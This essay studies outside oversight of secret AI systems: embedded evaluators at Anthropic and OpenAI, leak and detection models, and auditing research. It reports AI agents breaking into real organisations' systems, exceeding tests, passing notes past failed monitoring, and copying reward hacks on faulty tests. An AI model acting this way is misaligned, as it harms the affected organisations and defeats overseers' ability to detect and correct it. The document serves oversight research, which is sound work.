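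Part of the third step could happen without a new law. The government already helps choose the trusted partners and has published no criteria for them. If it left out independent evaluators, and developers agreed in order to stay on good terms with the government, the evaluators would see a model only after its release. They could not warn anyone about a fault before then, when the developer could still easily hold the model back.

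Nothing suggests that the government has begun removing testers for suspected leaks. But a tiny testing centre with more and more models to examine has reason to hand work to AI even if no one fears leaks. If it does, its human testers should at least repeat some of the tests themselves and use a different company's model to help assess the results.

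## Outside evaluators placed inside AI companies

In autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside researchers examine unreleased models and internal records from inside their offices. These embedded evaluators become part of the small group who understand a company's systems, but they are not its employees, so they are the best current test of whether a few trusted outsiders can judge a secret system. Both companies promised the access in September, having learned over the summer that their models had broken into real organisations' computers during tests.

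### Who noticed the break-ins

The public first heard of the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents when Hugging Face disclosed it in July. According to *We can't trust them completely* (Gioino, 2026), the agents had been passing notes to one another for months, but OpenAI's monitoring failed to flag what they were doing.

On 30 July Anthropic reported three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems. It had found them by searching about 141,000 transcripts, records of what a model wrote and did during a test. In August, staff found transcripts the search had missed while assembling files for METR, a nonprofit evaluator. Those transcripts included a fourth incident, from January, as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains.

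The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported another case on 4 August. It had given Claude Mythos 5 a simulated network to break into, and in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) credits the institute with observing and reporting the behaviour.

| Incident | Who brought it to light | When |
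|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face | The victim, an outsider | July 2026, after months of warning signs |
| Three Claude break-ins | Anthropic's staff | July 2026, in a search of old transcripts |
| A fourth Claude break-in | Anthropic's staff, while preparing files for an outsider | August 2026, about seven months late |
| Claude Mythos 5 exceeds its test | The British institute's testers, who were outsiders | Within weeks |

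Insiders found most of the break-ins, but only by going back through old records. Anthropic's staff, rather than METR, found the January incident, because they had to gather the files for someone else. An outside review can evidently help even before the reviewers start reading.

Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access. Claude reviewed these and found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. This is fairly reassuring, but Claude was judging its own conduct and that of its predecessors. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) names motivated reasoning as one of the faults behind the incidents. A model that convinces itself a real target is simulated might also accept that excuse in a transcript it reviews.

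People could not have done the work instead. Six evaluators who each read one transcript a minute, eight hours a day, would need about 12 years to read the flagged transcripts and more than 600 years to read the whole collection. Outsiders therefore have to rely on AI too. Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, told reporters that the AI tools investigators used on the OpenAI agents' records were "super, super unreliable". An evaluator can at least use a different company's model and read a random sample by hand.

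Outside testers also helped cause some of the incidents. One outside partner built all the tests in which Claude broke into the four systems, and a configuration error connected the tests to the internet. The British institute deliberately connected its test to the internet, as it normally did until it changed the rule. A ruler who wanted an excuse to keep evaluators out could cite both cases.

A company that notices an incident may still misjudge what it means. Anthropic wrote to Congress that the break-ins were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration, rather than evidence of misaligned goals" (quoted by a critic in Mowshowitz (2026), *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*). It later retreated from that letter. The configuration error explains how Claude reached real computers, but not why it carried on despite evidence that they were real. Anthropic had an obvious interest in blaming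 someone else's settings, and an outsider would have had less reason to stop at that explanation.

### Why testing the final model comes too late

Until recently, outside evaluators often received a model shortly before release, after the company had finished training it. Apollo Research objected to this in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (late September 2026), arguing that tests of the final version could not have caught the attack on Hugging Face, which happened much earlier in development.

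Apollo gave three reasons for starting sooner:

1. Some of the worst dangers may arise during internal deployment, as Apollo had already warned in 2025.
2. The danger depends partly on the company. An evaluator who receives only the model cannot tell whether the monitors cover every use of it, or what managers do when an alarm goes off.
3. A model may recognise a test and behave better than usual. For this reason Apollo Research (2026) had concluded in a paper from May that evaluators need deeper access, including to a model's inner workings.

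The case for an early start is convincing. An evaluator who joined OpenAI in the spring could have read the agents' notes, whereas one who tested the released model in the autumn could only have studied the model responsible after the incident. But access alone would not have been enough, since OpenAI's own staff had more of it than any evaluator is likely to get, and their monitoring still failed. An outsider would also have needed time to look where the staff were not looking, and somebody with the power to stop the tests would have had to listen. Apollo also had an interest in the conclusion, since it was preparing to become an embedded evaluator itself.

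### What the evaluators may see and publish

On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team "employee-like access". Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) likens the team to the examiners whom regulators place inside banks. It says some of the evidence about Anthropic's models could help criminals or competitors, so evaluators will see it and publish their conclusions. The six METR employees have company equipment and a workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto what the team publishes, a point Boero (2026) makes in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*.

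Altman had promised "employee-like access" at OpenAI too. The agreements the company announced on 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, are narrower, giving each of four organisations a particular job.

| Evaluator | What it can see | Limits on what it publishes |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Internal tools and information, much as an employee would | Anthropic can require narrow redactions |
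| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and approved employees | OpenAI can ask for redactions, and has to confirm what Apollo learns only from conversations |
| METR at OpenAI | Successive versions, transcripts and monitoring records from one very large training run | OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays |
| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models, their chains of thought, selected alignment tests and safety documents | As for METR, and it cannot publish results about models used only internally |
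| Goodfire at OpenAI | The inner workings of models | Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months. According to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), they will examine whether training rewards a model for undermining its developers' control, whether tests or internal use reveal such behaviour, and whether the model's reasoning would reveal it. METR can set its own priorities within the training run it is studying, which matters because a company that chooses what evaluators investigate can steer them away from awkward questions.

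The ban on discussing internal models seems the worst of the restrictions. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its staff will see at least one such model but may publish results only about released ones. If Apollo is right that some of the worst dangers arise before release, Transluce cannot tell the public what it finds in the internal models, where those dangers are most likely to appear. Its complete report will go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can press the executives but is part of the organisation being assessed.

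Redaction is easier to defend, since a report on a weak monitor might teach an AI or a criminal how to evade it. But a company might also redact embarrassing facts along with the confidential ones. Apollo's terms do not let OpenAI ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can also explain how redactions affect its conclusions, so readers who learn that important evidence is missing can at least trust the rest less.

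Delaying publication can also be reasonable. In its principles for assessors, OpenAI asks for time to fix problems before publication, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. This delay protects the public if outsiders could exploit the flaw, but it doesn't protect people whom the model may harm in the meantime. A long delay would therefore make sense only if the company stopped using the model until it had fixed the flaw.

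### Employees as a source of warnings

An evaluator cannot ask for a file she does not know exists. In the case of the NSA's alert list, eight oversight sessions passed before anyone asked the right question. Ordinary employees can tell an evaluator what to ask, and being able to talk to them may be the most useful part of her access.

OpenAI has especially limited evaluators' access to its staff. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the staff's Slack messages. If an employee OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve the company before any substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that assessors could ask to speak to other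 employees and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time.

The approval rule may deter employees who have something worrying to report. They would have to tell the company they wanted to talk to an outsider, a few weeks after it had dismissed three safety researchers. Two of them said the reasons included their contacts with outside groups. One of the three, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for two outside evaluators investigating the Hugging Face attack. Korbak described Altman's promise as an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly.

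Apollo can publish what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that her team switched off a monitor for a week because it slowed their work. Apollo would have to find the gap in the monitoring records or ask OpenAI to confirm the story. If OpenAI refused, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how that limited its conclusions. This is a decent compromise, because engineers can be wrong and gossip is poor evidence, but it works only if Apollo has access to the right records.

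### Who can end the access

Apollo's access lasts four months and Transluce's lasts six weeks, and OpenAI must agree to any extension. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow up in early 2027 with broader access. During the pilot, Transluce can ask to see additional material, and OpenAI decides whether to provide it. If OpenAI refuses, Transluce can appeal to executives and then to the board's safety committee. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

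Anthropic and OpenAI own the buildings, computers and accounts that the evaluators use, so either company could lock them out in an afternoon, whatever the contracts say. The evaluators' main protection is that they could disclose the lockout publicly, which would embarrass a company that had advertised its openness. Both companies also signed a White House accord in which companies pledged to work with independent evaluators, so a sudden eviction would break a promise to the government.

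### What METR concluded about Anthropic

Before the new arrangement began, METR had agreed to review the part of Anthropic's August risk report that argued misalignment in the company's models was unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the internal version of the report for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

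In its headings, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) claims that the company's models are unlikely to be very good at acting covertly, that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and that monitoring and other safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe even if some kinds of misalignment did occur. The report also includes Claude's review of the risk assessment, though Claude is an odd choice of reviewer because the argument is about whether it can be trusted.

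Jurkovic and colleagues agreed, as a best guess, that the risk as of July had been low, mainly because the models were not capable enough to do catastrophic harm. They gave much less weight to the safeguards and the alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

Examples in the internal version that Anthropic had withheld from the public also led the reviewers to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. This is the clearest evidence so far that deeper access can change an expert's judgement.

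Agreement of this kind is also short-lived, because it depends on the models staying weak. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had before late 2025. If the models' limited ability is the main reason to feel safe, faster progress means the safeguards will have to work sooner.

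METR had much better access for the November assessment. The equivalent of two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers. METR published its main conclusions and a table describing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

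The company heavily redacted a report based on deep access, after it had redacted nothing in a review of a single document. This is to be expected, since evaluators who see more will have more to say that a company wants to hide. The public gets better conclusions but less of the evidence for them, so it has to trust the evaluator more.

The assessment still revealed details that were missing from the public risk report. Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied 1.97, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). The public statement was defensible but more reassuring than the private one. In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks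 from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold in July, though it again agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low.

Small errors can come to light in the same way. In May, METR (2026) found that an earlier Anthropic report had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". METR thought the report's evidence was inadequate but accepted its conclusion because of newer evidence.

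METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion every time, which could raise doubts about its independence. But METR also wrote that the company was right for reasons other than the ones Anthropic gave, which an evaluator anxious to please would be unlikely to do. A better test of METR's independence will come when it thinks the risk is high and Anthropic disagrees.

### How independent the evaluators are

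METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, though companies give it access and free use of their models, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. It raised commitments of about $71 million in six months of 2026, so it can risk annoying a company. Transluce is also working at OpenAI without payment. Goodfire's independence is less clear. OpenAI reportedly considered buying it for more than $5 billion, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thought its assignment looked much like contract work. Goodfire reportedly turned the offer down, which counts in its favour.

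The risk of losing access may influence an evaluator more than money does. An organisation known for seeing what others cannot has a great deal to lose if a company shuts it out, and might soften parts of its report to avoid that. Transluce publishes the terms and every refused request, which makes this pressure easier to spot. The company also approves which Transluce employees may take part. It can fairly screen them for security risks, but it could use the same power to exclude a stubborn critic.

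Companies do have reason to worry about security, because every organisation that learns their secrets is another place they can be stolen from. METR reported two incidents in 2026 in which attackers stole a key for using public models and later probed its systems, although it believes they obtained nothing sensitive.

Small teams of outside evaluators can find a lot. In March, a single METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new weaknesses. In October, one person from METR and one from Redwood Research did the same at OpenAI, with a similar result. METR includes both exercises in its list of its work. The evaluators were trying to defeat systems that the builders presumably believed in, and that probably helped more than adding another dozen people to maintain them would have.

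Shared methods are harder to guard against than shared funding. METR now works at both Anthropic and OpenAI, and if its way of searching for deception misses something at one, it will probably miss the same thing at the other. Apollo Research pointed out, in arguing for outside reviews of training, that evaluators who work with several developers can build expertise that no single company has reason to develop. Concentrating the work makes the experts better but leaves fewer kinds of expert.

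In this respect, OpenAI's use of four organisations may be better than Anthropic's use of six people from one, even though OpenAI gives its evaluators less access. For example, Goodfire studies what happens inside a model, while Apollo looks for signs of subversion in its behaviour and reasoning. But OpenAI has mostly given the organisations separate tasks, so it would learn more about their blind spots if it asked two of them to examine the same model without consulting each other. Anthropic is also working with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, but gives them less access and more limited rights to publish.

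### If the ruler can jail the evaluator

METR's staff could safely publish a statement if Anthropic threw them out, but they might go to prison if the president with the loyalty-scoring system did so. Because of that risk, his promise not to veto a report would mean little, and so would the evaluators' right to announce that he had redacted it. Staff at domestic research centres with security clearances, like those proposed for the American government's tests, would be no safer under such a ruler.

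The president might still allow private reports, because he has a selfish reason to learn whether his AI obeys him. An evaluator could tell him without telling the public, much as Transluce will send its full findings to OpenAI's board committee. But the evaluator would need the courage to report that the system the president relies on to find traitors is accusing loyal officials. Ivan Proskurov gave Stalin unwelcome reports in private and was still executed.

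The president could test whether his evaluators are willing to report bad news. His engineers would plant several known errors in a copy of the system, including some embarrassing ones, and he would see which ones the evaluators reported. If they don't report a planted rule that flatters his suspicions, he will know that they either missed it or hid it from him. He would have to trust the engineers, but only to keep a short list of errors secret.

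Foreign evaluators would be harder to intimidate, especially if they did most of their work in their home countries and had a government to protect them. Soviet ministries, for example, could not punish the Western analysts who drew attention to Chernobyl's control rods. A foreign team could also promise to publish a statement every three months. If one failed to appear, people abroad would know that something was wrong, even if the team could not say what. But a president afraid of leaks would be especially reluctant to admit foreigners, because they can go home with what they have learned.

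An openly hostile state would be good at finding faults, but it would often have reason to keep quiet about ordinary ones that weaken its rival. If it discovered the AI's false rule about complaints, it could let the president go on arresting his most careful officials. But it would probably warn him about an AI that was about to escape everyone's control, because that would threaten its own people too.

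Two foreign teams that distrust each other might do better. The president could pay each team for faults the other missed, so a team that hid a fault would risk losing the money and its reputation when the other reported it. This would work best if at least one of their governments preferred him to stay in power, since otherwise both might gain from saying nothing. The teams would also have to keep their tests secret from each other and from the president's engineers, who could train the AI to pass them. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) make a milder version of this point about companies in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, arguing that evaluators need to protect their tests just as developers need to protect their models.

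The president would still have to believe what the teams told him, and he might dismiss it as a foreign trick, as Stalin did with the British warnings.

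## How much the risk rises as the circle shrinks

Even a president who believed every warning would need to know how many people he could safely lose. A simple model gives a rough answer. Its inputs are illustrative, because nobody has measured them for a secret AI system, but the model helps show which inputs matter most.

### The ruler's trade-off

Suppose the system has a serious fault, and each member of the informed circle has a 2% chance, s, of noticing and reporting it in time (within a year). If n people work independently, the chance that none of them reports it in time is (1 − s)ⁿ. For 20 people, that is 0.98²⁰, or 67%. Suppose also that each person has a 0.5% chance of leaking the secret in a year. The chance of at least one leak is then 1 − 0.995ⁿ.

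| People in the circle | Chance that all miss the fault | Chance of a leak |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13% | 39% |
| 40 (the president's original circle) | 45% | 18% |
| 28 (after he dismisses a dozen) | 57% | 13% |
| 20 | 67% | 10% |
| 5 | 90% | 2% |

If the chances stay the same every year, a group of 100 people takes a little over a year on average to find the fault, a group of 20 takes three years, and a group of five takes ten.

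The first dismissals add the least risk. As the group shrinks from 100 people to 20, each dismissal raises the chance of missing a fault by about two-thirds of a percentage point. From 20 to five, each raises it by more than one and a half points, because fewer colleagues remain who might catch the same fault.

Whether a cut makes sense for the ruler depends on how likely a serious fault is and how much a leak or a missed fault would hurt him. Cutting the circle from 100 people to 20 lowers the chance of a leak by 30 percentage points. If the system certainly has a serious fault, the cut also raises the chance of missing it by more than 50 points, so it makes sense only if a leak would hurt him nearly twice as much as a missed fault. If he thinks there is a one in ten chance of such a fault, the cut makes sense even if a leak would hurt him only a fifth as much as a missed fault. A ruler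 who has never seen his AI misbehave will therefore find dismissals easy to justify, and each one leaves fewer people who could correct his opinion.

### Why the number of people can mislead

People differ in how likely they are to notice a fault and speak up. Suppose ten of the 100 are unusually observant and brave, and each has a 10% chance of reporting a given fault, while the other 90 each have a 1% chance. The chance that nobody reports it is then 14%. If the ruler dismisses ten people at random, he will typically lose one of the observant ones and nine others, and that chance rises to 17%. If he dismisses all ten observant ones, it rises to 40%, even though the same number of people remain. A purge guided by suspicion, like Stalin's, tends to resemble the second case.

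Good people can also replace a much larger number of average ones. Twenty people who each have a 15% chance of finding the fault would together miss it only 4% of the time, compared with 13% for the original 100. Each of them is worth about eight people with a 2% chance. The smaller group is also less likely to leak (10% against 39%). A ruler who fears leaks should find this the most attractive result in the model, provided he can find such people and is willing to let them work.

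The assumption that people work independently is more doubtful. Suppose there is a 20% chance, c, that the fault lies in a blind spot everyone shares, for example because they all rely on test data with the same error as the training data. The chance of a miss becomes c + (1 − c)(1 − s)ⁿ. With 100 people it is 31% instead of 13%, and with a thousand it is still 20%. Adding people cannot push it below c. At Oak Ridge, one visiting physicist caught a problem that another dozen officers who trusted the figure for a bomb would have missed.

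A report also achieves nothing if the ruler ignores it. If 100 people each have a 2% chance of reporting a fault, there is an 87% chance that at least one of them will. If the ruler makes up his mind once about each fault and dismisses half of them, the chance that he corrects it falls to 43%. If he instead judges every report separately and ignores half, the chance is 63%, because a second or third person may report the same fault. A large circle therefore helps much more with a ruler who is merely busy than with one who, like Stalin in June 1941, has already made up his mind.

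### How often secrets leak

The ruler's case for a small circle depends heavily on how likely each person is to leak. *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (Grimes, 2016) estimated this likelihood from three American secrets that insiders exposed. It assumed that each secret had at least an even chance of exposure by the time it came out. It then calculated a minimum yearly chance of a leak per person from how long the secret had lasted and how many people might have known it.

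| Secret | People counted | Years until exposure | Yearly chance per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| The NSA's PRISM surveillance programme | 30,000 | 6 | 0.0004% |
| The Tuskegee study, which withheld penicillin from men with syphilis | 6,700 | 25 | 0.0004% |
| Unsound forensic tests at the FBI | 500 | 6 | 0.0245% |

The model's 0.5% is about 20 times the highest of these rates and more than a thousand times the lowest. But Grimes deliberately counted too many people, which makes each one look less likely to leak. He wanted to show that huge conspiracies, such as a faked moon landing, would be exposed even on assumptions that favoured the conspirators. For the PRISM case, he counted the NSA's entire staff of 30,000. Robbins (2017), in *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up*, objected that the real number could have been in the hundreds or even the tens.

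The FBI case shows how much the estimate depends on who is counted. If only the laboratory's 28 specialists in hair analysis count, Grimes's formula gives about 0.44% a year, close to the model's figure. That count is probably too small, because the complaints concerned much more than hair. Still, a rate between 0.02% and 0.44% a year seems reasonable for this case.

Robbins also complained that three cases are very few, that none involves a group of ten or twenty, and that the data leave out secrets nobody ever exposed. Including such secrets would lower the estimates. The philosopher Ryan Ross calculated in *Can You Keep a Secret?* that, at Grimes's lowest rate, a secret shared by 100 people would take about 7,327 years to reach a 95% chance of exposure. Grimes's argument therefore cannot rule out small conspiracies.

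At the highest of Grimes's three rates, a group of 100 people has about a 2% chance of a leak in a year, and a group of 20 has about a 0.5% chance. Dismissing 80 people would lower the yearly risk by only about two percentage points. However, Grimes studied leaks that exposed scandals to the public, and such data would not include a spy who secretly sells a system's design to a foreign service. A ruler who worries mainly about espionage can reasonably assume a higher rate.

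Grimes also tried to model a shrinking group of conspirators, but made a mistake. In his graphs, the total chance of exposure rose for some years and then fell as people died or disappeared, which is impossible because an exposed secret cannot become secret again. nmrqip (2016) pointed this out three days after publication in *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*, a comment on the journal's website. The journal's handling editor accepted the criticism but said the results for groups of constant size still stood. Grimes's follow-up, *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (2021), uses a formula that adds up the risk over time, so the total can no longer fall.

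A ruler could make a similar mistake about his own staff, because people he dismisses still remember what they know. An engineer stops looking for faults when she loses her job, but she can describe the scoring method to a newspaper for years afterwards. If the ruler dismisses 80 of his 100 people and leaves them free, the chance of a miss rises to 67% while the chance of a leak stays at 39%. The chance of a leak may even rise, since Grimes thought that removing conspirators quickly would cause panic and disunity among the rest. Unless the ruler imprisons the people he dismissed, the dismissals help keep secret only what he changes later.

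The FBI scandal also shows that internal warnings can fail. Frederic Whitehurst, who eventually exposed it, wrote several hundred letters to his superiors between 1992 and 1997, which they ignored. A later official review found that at least 26 of the 28 hair analysts had given misleading testimony. Another 28 analysts with the same training would presumably have given misleading testimony too.

### How often people find a hidden fault

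The chance that someone will notice a fault is harder to estimate, but researchers have planted faults in AI models and asked others to find them. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to exploit flaws in how people grade AI models, and to conceal that it was doing so. Three of the four teams that investigated without knowing the answer found the hidden objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) cites this result and a less encouraging one, in which investigators who could only question the models and read their replies failed to identify those that were deliberately underperforming.

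People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used AI investigators, which they could run many times:

1. They trained 56 versions of a model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations or subtly favouring Russia's interests.
2. They trained every version not to confess.
3. An AI investigator questioned each version, sometimes with an extra tool, until it had written a set amount of text.
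4. The investigator made ten guesses, and succeeded if any of them was right.

Investigators who could only chat with the model succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. It used a second AI to write many text openings, which the model under investigation then continued, often revealing what was in its training. Against the hardest versions to investigate, the average success rate across all tools was 22.2%.

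The results also show how a shared blind spot arises. One version in a group of models had learned to criticise laws that regulate AI. Investigators who could only chat with the model found this in one run out of 16. Those with a tool that describes a model's internal activity in ordinary language found it in 14. If the runs are independent, ten investigators who could only chat would all miss the behaviour about half the time, whereas one with the better tool would miss it one time in eight. A ruler who could add only one more investigator should give that person access that his present staff lack.

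These success rates are far higher than the model's 2%, but the investigators had a much easier task than a real engineer. They knew there was something to find, and looking for it was their whole job. They could also be wrong nine times out of ten without being punished, whereas an engineer who brought the president nine false alarms and one real fault might not be allowed to keep looking. Sheshadri and colleagues also warn that behaviours planted by narrow training may be easier to find than faults that arise on their own.

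### Who exposes corporate fraud

Corporate fraud gives some evidence about who raises the alarm outside a laboratory. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2007), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, examined reported frauds at American companies. Employees exposed 19% of them, industry regulators 16%, the media 14%, auditors 14% and the stock-market regulator 6%. People with an explicit duty to find fraud exposed only 35% of the cases before Congress tightened the rules with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, and slightly more than half afterwards.

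A sealed AI project shuts out journalists and most regulators. Employees and auditors, the people most likely to remain, together exposed only a third of these frauds. Secrecy wouldn't have hidden all the rest, since some would surely have come out eventually. The study also includes only frauds that somebody exposed, so it can't show how many were never found. But it is good evidence that an organisation rarely knows in advance who will find its problems, so it is risky to keep only the people whose job is to look for them.

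In the published study, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010) attribute the pattern partly to differences in people's access to information and in how much money or reputation they could gain. The earlier version found that rewards for exposing fraud against the government influenced detection without increasing the number of frivolous lawsuits. The president could copy this by paying anyone who finds a fault in his AI. A reward might raise s more cheaply than hiring would, but it would work only if people believed they could collect the money and leave safely.

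### When extra people make things worse

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many experts wanted more guards at American nuclear sites. The political scientist Scott Sagan warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that extra guards could increase the danger they were supposed to reduce. Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires* explains Sagan's reasoning with aircraft engines. A plane with more engines is less likely to lose all its power, but any one of them could catch fire and destroy the plane. Similarly, an extra guard may be working for the terrorists.

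Ghaffarzadegan simulated a site that kept hiring guards faster than it could supervise them. Security improved at first, then declined because the larger force was easier to infiltrate. An AI project can largely avoid this problem if most of its inspectors can examine the system but not change it.

Sagan's other warning was that people do less when they think someone else will do the job. Suppose a ruler expands his circle from 20 people to 100, and each becomes only a fifth as likely to notice and report the fault, so s falls from 2% to 0.4%. The chance of a miss stays at 67%, but five times as many people could leak. In the AuditBench experiment, something similar happened to AI investigators that were given summaries of another program's tests. In runs where they read the summaries, they questioned the model about a third as often as usual, and investigators with access to the summaries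 found slightly fewer of the hidden behaviours overall.

According to Ghaffarzadegan, Sagan's critics included Yellman, who thought Sagan had overemphasised the pitfalls of redundancy, and Carroll, who thought its main effect was to make people feel safe. That feeling could be especially harmful to a ruler, who might give his AI more power because a hundred people had supposedly checked it. In *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, Bunn (2004) agreed with Sagan that guards affect one another's performance, and saw the same difficulty wherever managers decide how many people to assign to a safety-critical task.

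Sagan's warnings are a reason not to add people carelessly, but they give little support to a purge. People are less likely to leave a check to their colleagues if a named person is responsible for each one. They are also less likely to copy one another's mistakes if they write down their findings before comparing them.

### Whether AI monitors can replace the missing people

The strongest case for replacing people with AI is that an AI monitor can catch faults without anyone new learning the secret. Suppose a ruler with 20 people adds a monitor that catches 80% of faults. If it works independently of them, the chance that a fault goes unnoticed falls from 67% to 13%, the same as with 100 people.

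The monitor doesn't help if it can't detect the fault, which might happen if it was trained on the president's own arrest records. The chance of a miss would then go back to 67%, and adding more copies of the monitor would not lower it. Using different companies' models should help, but only if they make different mistakes.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, compared the mistakes of 130 language models on two sets of multiple-choice questions. Two accurate models will agree on most questions simply because both are usually right. The researchers therefore measured how far the models' agreement exceeded what chance would produce. A simplified version of their score is:

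(observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

For example, suppose two monitors each judge 90% of cases correctly. If their mistakes are independent, both are right 81% of the time and both are wrong 1% of the time, so they agree in 82% of cases. If instead both are right 85% of the time and both are wrong 5% of the time, they agree in 90% of cases, and the score is (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44. The second monitor then repeats half of the first one's mistakes instead of a tenth. The full measure also accounts for the models' confidence and whether they choose the same wrong answer.

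More capable models made more similar mistakes, even when Goel and colleagues compared only models from different developers. Models also gave higher marks to other models that resembled them, even after the researchers allowed for the models' accuracy. A large model from the Chinese Qwen family accepted 71% of a small Qwen model's answers and 67% of a larger Llama model's, although the small Qwen model had scored lower on multiple-choice versions of the questions (41%, against 51% for the Llama model).

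The models in that study are now old, and the questions tested knowledge and reasoning rather than the ability to spot misalignment. A better monitor catches more faults on its own, but if the trend has continued, a second check by another company's model adds less than a ruler would expect.

AI systems can also influence one another while they work. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave AI agents programming problems with one incorrect test, which honest code would fail. Vaid told the agents not to cheat, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. In the first experiment, 7% of agents working alone cheated. In teams that shared a record of their work, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% of those who had seen only honest work.

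Vaid then added an AI reviewer, which approved only one of 172 cheats. Even so, 59 of the 172 agents who saw its verdicts cheated. Most of those 59 had seen the cheat marked as rejected. The rejected code still showed them how to pass the faulty test, which may be why they copied it. A monitor that catches a cheat may therefore need to hide it from the other agents, though Vaid did not test this.

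Warnings from honest agents worked better. In one experiment, 61 of 80 agents cheated when the record contained one cheater and no warning. After one warning, 12 cheated, and after two warnings, 2 did. But once the system had accepted the cheat, 82% of agents still cheated despite warnings. For a ruler who uses teams of AI agents, an early warning may be worth more than a later, more thorough review.

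The choice of model also mattered. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it had seen an accepted cheat, so its s for this fault was close to 100%. But the instructions had invited such reports, and Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did. A ruler would have to test his monitors on the kinds of fault he fears, and would need people who could judge the results.

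Agents outside such experiments have a mixed record. Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* reports no evidence so far that any of the OpenAI agents behind the attack on Hugging Face tried to report or stop it. In a Google DeepMind experiment, about 24% of the agents protested when fake mathematical proofs spread through their group, according to the technology site tbreak. They checked the fakes, warned others and filed complaints. This made no difference because they could not enforce the rules and nobody with the power to stop the fakes was listening. In one run, the fakes helped to clear the last 34 problems in 27 minutes.

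AI can probably replace most of the people who read logs and run routine tests, but it is a poor replacement for the few who look for faults that all the monitors might miss.

### Four ways to arrange the circle

A ruler can combine these ideas to compare arrangements. The chance that he corrects a fault is the product of the chance that it is not a shared blind spot, the chance that somebody reports it, and the chance that he acts on the report. The inputs below are again illustrative.

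| Arrangement | People | Each person's chance of reporting | Shared blind spot | Ruler acts on a report | Fault stays uncorrected | Leak in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A handful of loyalists | 5 | 2% | 30% | 50% | 97% | 2% |
| A sealed team | 20 | 2% | 30% | 50% | 88% | 10% |
| A small team with deep access and protected reporting | 20 | 15% | 10% | 90% | 22% | 10% |
| Public scrutiny | 10,000 | 0.05% | 20% | 90% | 28% | Already public |

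The loyalists are the safest choice against leaks but nearly useless against faults. The table may even overstate their usefulness. The ruler would probably trust their reports more than a stranger's, but people he chose for loyalty are less likely to bring him a report he won't like.

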